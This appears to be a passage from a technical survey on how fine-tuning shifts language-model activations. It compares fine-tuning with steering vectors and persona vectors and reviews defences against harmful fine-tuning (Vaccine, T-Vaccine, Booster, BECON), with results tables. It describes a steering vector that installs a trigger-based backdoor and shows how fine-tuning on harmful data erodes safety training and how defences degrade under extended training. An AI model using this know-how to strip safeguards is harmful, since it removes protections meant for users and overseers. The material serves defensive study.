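None of the three new outputs matches an old one, so all three are drift-reachable and none was input-reachable. The perturbations are nearly equal because the prompts' activations have nearly equal first coordinates. Adding the steering vector (0, 0.3) to the original model would therefore reproduce the fine-tuned outputs to within 0.02. But if a fourth prompt had the activation (−3, 1), its perturbation would point the opposite way, and no single steering vector would work for all four prompts.

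In a real network, fine-tuning changes many weight matrices, so later layers receive inputs that have already drifted. If the input h to a matrix W moves by δ and W changes by ΔW, the output becomes Wh + Wδ + ΔW·h + ΔW·δ. The first-order approximation drops the last term because it is the product of two small changes.

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derived this approximation for the feed-forward layers of current language models. A small change to a layer's weights has nearly the same form as a small change to its input, except that changing the output matrix adds a term that a perturbation after the layer can account for but one before it can't. They also trained activation-dependent perturbations to the residual stream after each layer. These used 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model has and came, on average, within 0.2% to 0.9%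 of the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning and steering are not equivalent in general. For example, suppose a layer computes x + ReLU(x), which maps −1 to −1 and 1 to 2. Fine-tuning can triple the ReLU term, so that 1 maps to 4 and −1 still maps to −1. Steering that multiplies the layer's output by a constant cannot reproduce this change, because it would need a factor of 2 for the input 1 and a factor of 1 for the input −1.

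### Fine-tuning that acts like a steering vector

Some fine-tuning comes close to adding one fixed vector to a model's activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that draw conclusions not stated in their training data. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in many scenarios may later describe itself as a risk-taker. Another, trained only on distances between "City 12345" and known cities, may work out which city it is.

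Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on such tasks with LoRA, and in their main analysis they placed the added weights in a single feed-forward layer. The added matrix had rank 64, so it could push activations in up to 64 independent directions. They measured the perturbation at 40 token positions, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of perturbations had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter had learned to move activations along one line, even on text that had nothing to do with the task. (Taking absolute values hides whether it always pushed the same way.)

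They then extracted that direction and added it, at a fixed strength, to the model without the adapter. This reproduced the behaviour, but less reliably, and it generalised worse. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on every task except one involving a backdoor.

In that task, the model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding the same vector to the final token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, still produced the right behaviour on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to work by changing what the final token attends to, because restoring the original attention queries in all layers removed the effect. The effect of a constant perturbation can therefore depend on the input. Neither the vector nor LoRA got the model to report that it had a backdoor, which was the actual test of out-of-context reasoning.

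The direction of drift was hard to predict. In a task about unnamed functions, the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate, which is the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its codename. Training with another random seed also gave a substantially different vector. A defender who trains against one plausible direction could easily miss the one that fine-tuning produces.

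These results may not extend to fine-tuning in general. On the function and city tasks, adapters in every layer barely produced the out-of-context behaviour, so the evidence there comes from adapters in one layer. The trained vectors for those tasks also acted only on the codename's tokens.

### When the text changes more than the weights

Drift can also vary with the kind of text. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that instruction tuning sharply rotated the directions encoding quantities such as uncertainty, but mainly on the tuned model's own replies.

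That change in direction is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because comparing a base model on web text with a tuned model on its own replies mixes the effect of new weights with the effect of new text. A control experiment kept the weights and chat format fixed and varied only whether the assistant's replies came from the tuned model or from a smaller Qwen model. The directions for the two kinds of reply were nearly as far apart as those in the original comparison. Training may still have taught the model to treat its own text differently.

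It is also uncertain whether the curves kept their shape as they turned. On a scale where 1 means the same shape, the paper's appendix gives a similarity of at least 0.79 for six of eight quantities, but the main text gives 0.2 to 0.5.

Even a large rotation may not affect behaviour. Pushing activations along the tuned model's curve for output uncertainty should have changed that uncertainty by up to 0.93 nats, but changed it by only 0.04 to 0.06. Pushing them along the curve for the latest token's surprisal had a much larger effect. Researchers who find drift in a quantity they can read from the activations still have to check whether the model uses that quantity.

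### Persona vectors and preventive steering

Persona vectors can track drift along directions chosen for their behavioural meaning. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three co-workers introduced them in *Persona Vectors*. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, to build a difference-of-means vector for it.

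A developer can measure drift along a persona vector v of length one by running the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and computing v · (mean activation after − mean activation before). In the toy model with v = (0, 1), the shift is about 0.30. According to *VSPO* (2026), researchers use persona vectors this way to monitor changes in a model's personality and to intervene during or after training. A shift that tracks a trait is a useful warning, but it may not be the whole change, since fine-tuning may also move activations in other directions. The vectors may also become outdated. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which uses persona vectors to map the traits of open-weight models, leaves open whether its map still holds after fine-tuning.

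In preventive steering, the developer adds the unwanted trait's vector while fine-tuning the model and removes it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training data requires an activation of h + tv, and steering adds cv. The weights then have to learn only the remaining (t − c)v, which is the only shift left once steering stops. If c equals t, the weights learn no shift along v, and if c is larger, they learn a shift away from the trait. This account assumes that the data affect the trait only through v.

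*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three models, fine-tuning each on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, with steering coefficients from 0 to 3. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait 89% to 100% of the time. The table gives trait expression at coefficient 3, and the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench at coefficients 0 and 3.

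| Model | Trait | Trait expression | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The vector only partly prevented the traits. Either the coefficient was too small or the weights learned the traits through directions other than v. The second explanation would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that different training runs produce the same behaviour through different vectors.

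The hallucination vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. Fine-tuning on hallucination data had made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracted this damage. Drift from one dataset evidently changes several behaviours, and one vector can block some of those changes but not others. General knowledge and coherence stayed nearly constant, so testing abilities alone would not have revealed the effect on safety.

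The gain in safety was also incomplete. On a different set of unsafe prompts, compliance levelled off at about 25% to 30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37% to 43% in the larger one. Each result comes from a single run.

Steering during training can also build a behaviour into a model's weights. *VSPO* uses steering vectors in reinforcement learning to vary the model's outputs more along a chosen trait, so that training can reward the desired ones.

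### Vaccine: safety training under simulated drift

Other defences prepare the model for harmful drift. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can't reliably filter every customer's data, and a small share of harmful examples can undo safety training. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) measured how far fine-tuning on such data moves the outputs of attention layers on the original safety data. The more harmful examples the customer's data contained, the further the activations moved and the more harmful answers the model gave. *Vaccine* concludes that the drift breaks the safety training, but the experiment didn't establish whether the drift causes the harmful answers or only accompanies them.

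Vaccine changes only the safety training that comes before the customer's fine-tuning. Each step runs as follows:

1. Run the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the output eₗ of every attention layer l.
2. Set the perturbation for each layer to εₗ = ρgₗ/‖g‖, where gₗ is that layer's gradient and g joins the gradients of all layers. The perturbations then have a combined length of ρ.
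3. Run the model again with each εₗ added, and update the weights to make the safe answers likely anyway.

This is close to untargeted latent adversarial training with one gradient step in place of a longer search. It doubles training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step for Llama-2-7B, and adds about 0.1 GB of memory. The company does this training once, however many customers it has.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a sentiment task, SST2, with harmful examples mixed in. Their harmful score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe. When 5% of the data was harmful, the score was 52.6% after ordinary safety training and 42.8% after Vaccine. At 20%, the scores were closer, at 60.0% and 56.6%. Vaccine also scored lower when the fine-tuning data was entirely clean (42.4% against 48.6%), so part of its advantage was present without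 any harmful drift. From clean data to 20% harmful data, its score rose more than the score for ordinary training did. The results are therefore evidence of resistance to drift only up to about 5% harmful data, where Vaccine's score hardly moved.

Random noise worked less well than gradient-based perturbations. The noise setting that lowered the harmful score to 53.6% also lowered accuracy on the sentiment task to 69.6%. Gradient-based perturbations lowered the harmful score to 49.0%, with accuracy at 93.6%.

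### Successors and later tests

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that perturbing every layer was counterproductive. Perturbing about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6%, while perturbing all 32 gave 23.75%. At each step, T-Vaccine picks eight layers at random, favouring those where harmful examples produce large gradients. Perturbing and training only these layers reduces memory use from 34 GB to 23 GB. The combined length of the perturbations stays the same, so each chosen layer gets a larger one, and the choice of layers may not explain all of the improvement.

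Booster, another successor, perturbs the weights instead of the activations. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes its update. Booster computes g, the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, takes a small trial step that reduces this loss, computes the new gradient g′, and restores the weights. It then adds λ(g − g′) to the ordinary safety gradient, which steers training towards weights where a harmful step reduces the harmful loss only slightly. The trial step moves activations by an actual ΔW·h, so Booster simulates drift more faithfully than Vaccine.

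*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) re-tested Vaccine and Booster alongside its own method, BECON. The table compares harmful scores from three papers for Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned each time on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest from SST2.

| Tested by | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 60.0% | 56.6% | |
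| Liu and colleagues | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% (T-Vaccine) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 36.3% | 44.2% | 14.3% (Booster) |

With the same model, task and share of harmful data, Vaccine's effect ranges across papers from a reduction of 26 points to an increase of 8. The papers differ in their safety data and training settings, and Vaccine is evidently sensitive to such details. Nguyen and colleagues tried nine combinations of model and task. Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training in six of them, while Booster did better in all nine. They averaged over three random seeds, but they were promoting a competing method and may have tuned Vaccine less carefully than its inventors did.

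BECON builds on Booster's idea. It penalises weights from which one training step on harmful data would reduce the loss on that data. It also distorts the curvature of that loss to slow training. On a mathematics task, the harmful score was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 10.4% with the penalty alone, 20.1% with the curvature term alone and 3.7% with both.

It is unclear whether combining Vaccine and Booster helps. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two as complementary. Akram and colleagues combined them, using about four times the compute of ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned the models on purely harmful data. The model trained with Booster alone still refused 50% of harmful requests, and the one trained with Vaccine alone refused 30%. Models trained with both refused 20% in one run and 40% in another with identical settings.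 The test used only ten prompts and included no undefended model, so these results can't show which approach is best.

None of these defences stops an attacker who keeps training. *Antibody* (2026) warns that defences of this kind may fail under many training steps or high learning rates, and Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this with purely harmful data. BECON's harmful score was 1.0% after 5 passes through the data, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. Two older defences, TAR and RepNoise, ended at about 55%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. The tests may also overstate how well the defences work because, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* points out, they mostly use the same kind of harmful data as the defender's.

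### Which perturbations resemble drift

Robustness to bounded perturbations protects better against limited drift than against prompts. The length of ΔW·h is at most ‖ΔW‖·‖h‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the most that ΔW can stretch any vector. In the toy model, this bound is 0.316 for the activation (3, 1), close to the actual 0.3. If a model behaves well under every perturbation up to that length, it withstands any weight change of size ‖ΔW‖ in that layer. A fine-tuning service can keep ΔW small by limiting the number of steps and the learning rate, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without those limits.

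The ball also contains many perturbations that fine-tuning could hardly cause. Suppose two prompts have activations 0.1 apart, and a worst-case search pushes them in opposite directions by 1 each. A single weight change could produce both shifts only if it amplified the difference between the activations by a factor of at least 20. Vaccine doesn't require its perturbations to come from a single weight change, so it may train against states that no plausible fine-tuning reaches. Booster's trial step avoids this because it applies the same ΔW to every example. This may partly explain why Booster did better in the re-test, although nobody has isolated this cause.

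Chen and colleagues, whose work on loss landscapes links weight changes to input changes, moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along random, worst-case and real fine-tuning directions, all scaled to the same length. Along random directions, the model kept its abilities up to some distance and then lost them. Much the same happened along the direction from the standard model to its developer's long-context version. The model was less robust along the direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, it quickly lost its safety but kept its mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Along the worst-case direction, it lost every ability almost at once.

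Random noise is therefore a reasonable model of benign fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also pretrained a small GPT-2 model with Gaussian noise in its weights, and it forgot less during later fine-tuning than a model trained against worst-case weight changes.

Random noise is a poor model of harmful fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues prove that robustness to weight noise bounds the damage from any fine-tuning, but the bound is very loose. If a model stays safe 90% of the time with noise of standard deviation 0.003 added to every weight, the theorem guarantees that it stays safe at least 50% of the time only for weight changes with a Euclidean length below about 0.004. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise itself has a length of about 250.

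Fine-tuning moves activations in those off-manifold directions that one weight change can produce across many prompts, including some steering vectors. The single-layer adapters in Gemma show that a steered state that no prompt produces in the original model can lie close to an ordinary state of a fine-tuned model. Harmful fine-tuning may similarly push activations against the refusal direction. If so, a model that resists refusal steering should also be harder to make harmful through fine-tuning. None of these experiments measured that, and Wang and colleagues found varied directions, which suggests that protecting one would not be enough.
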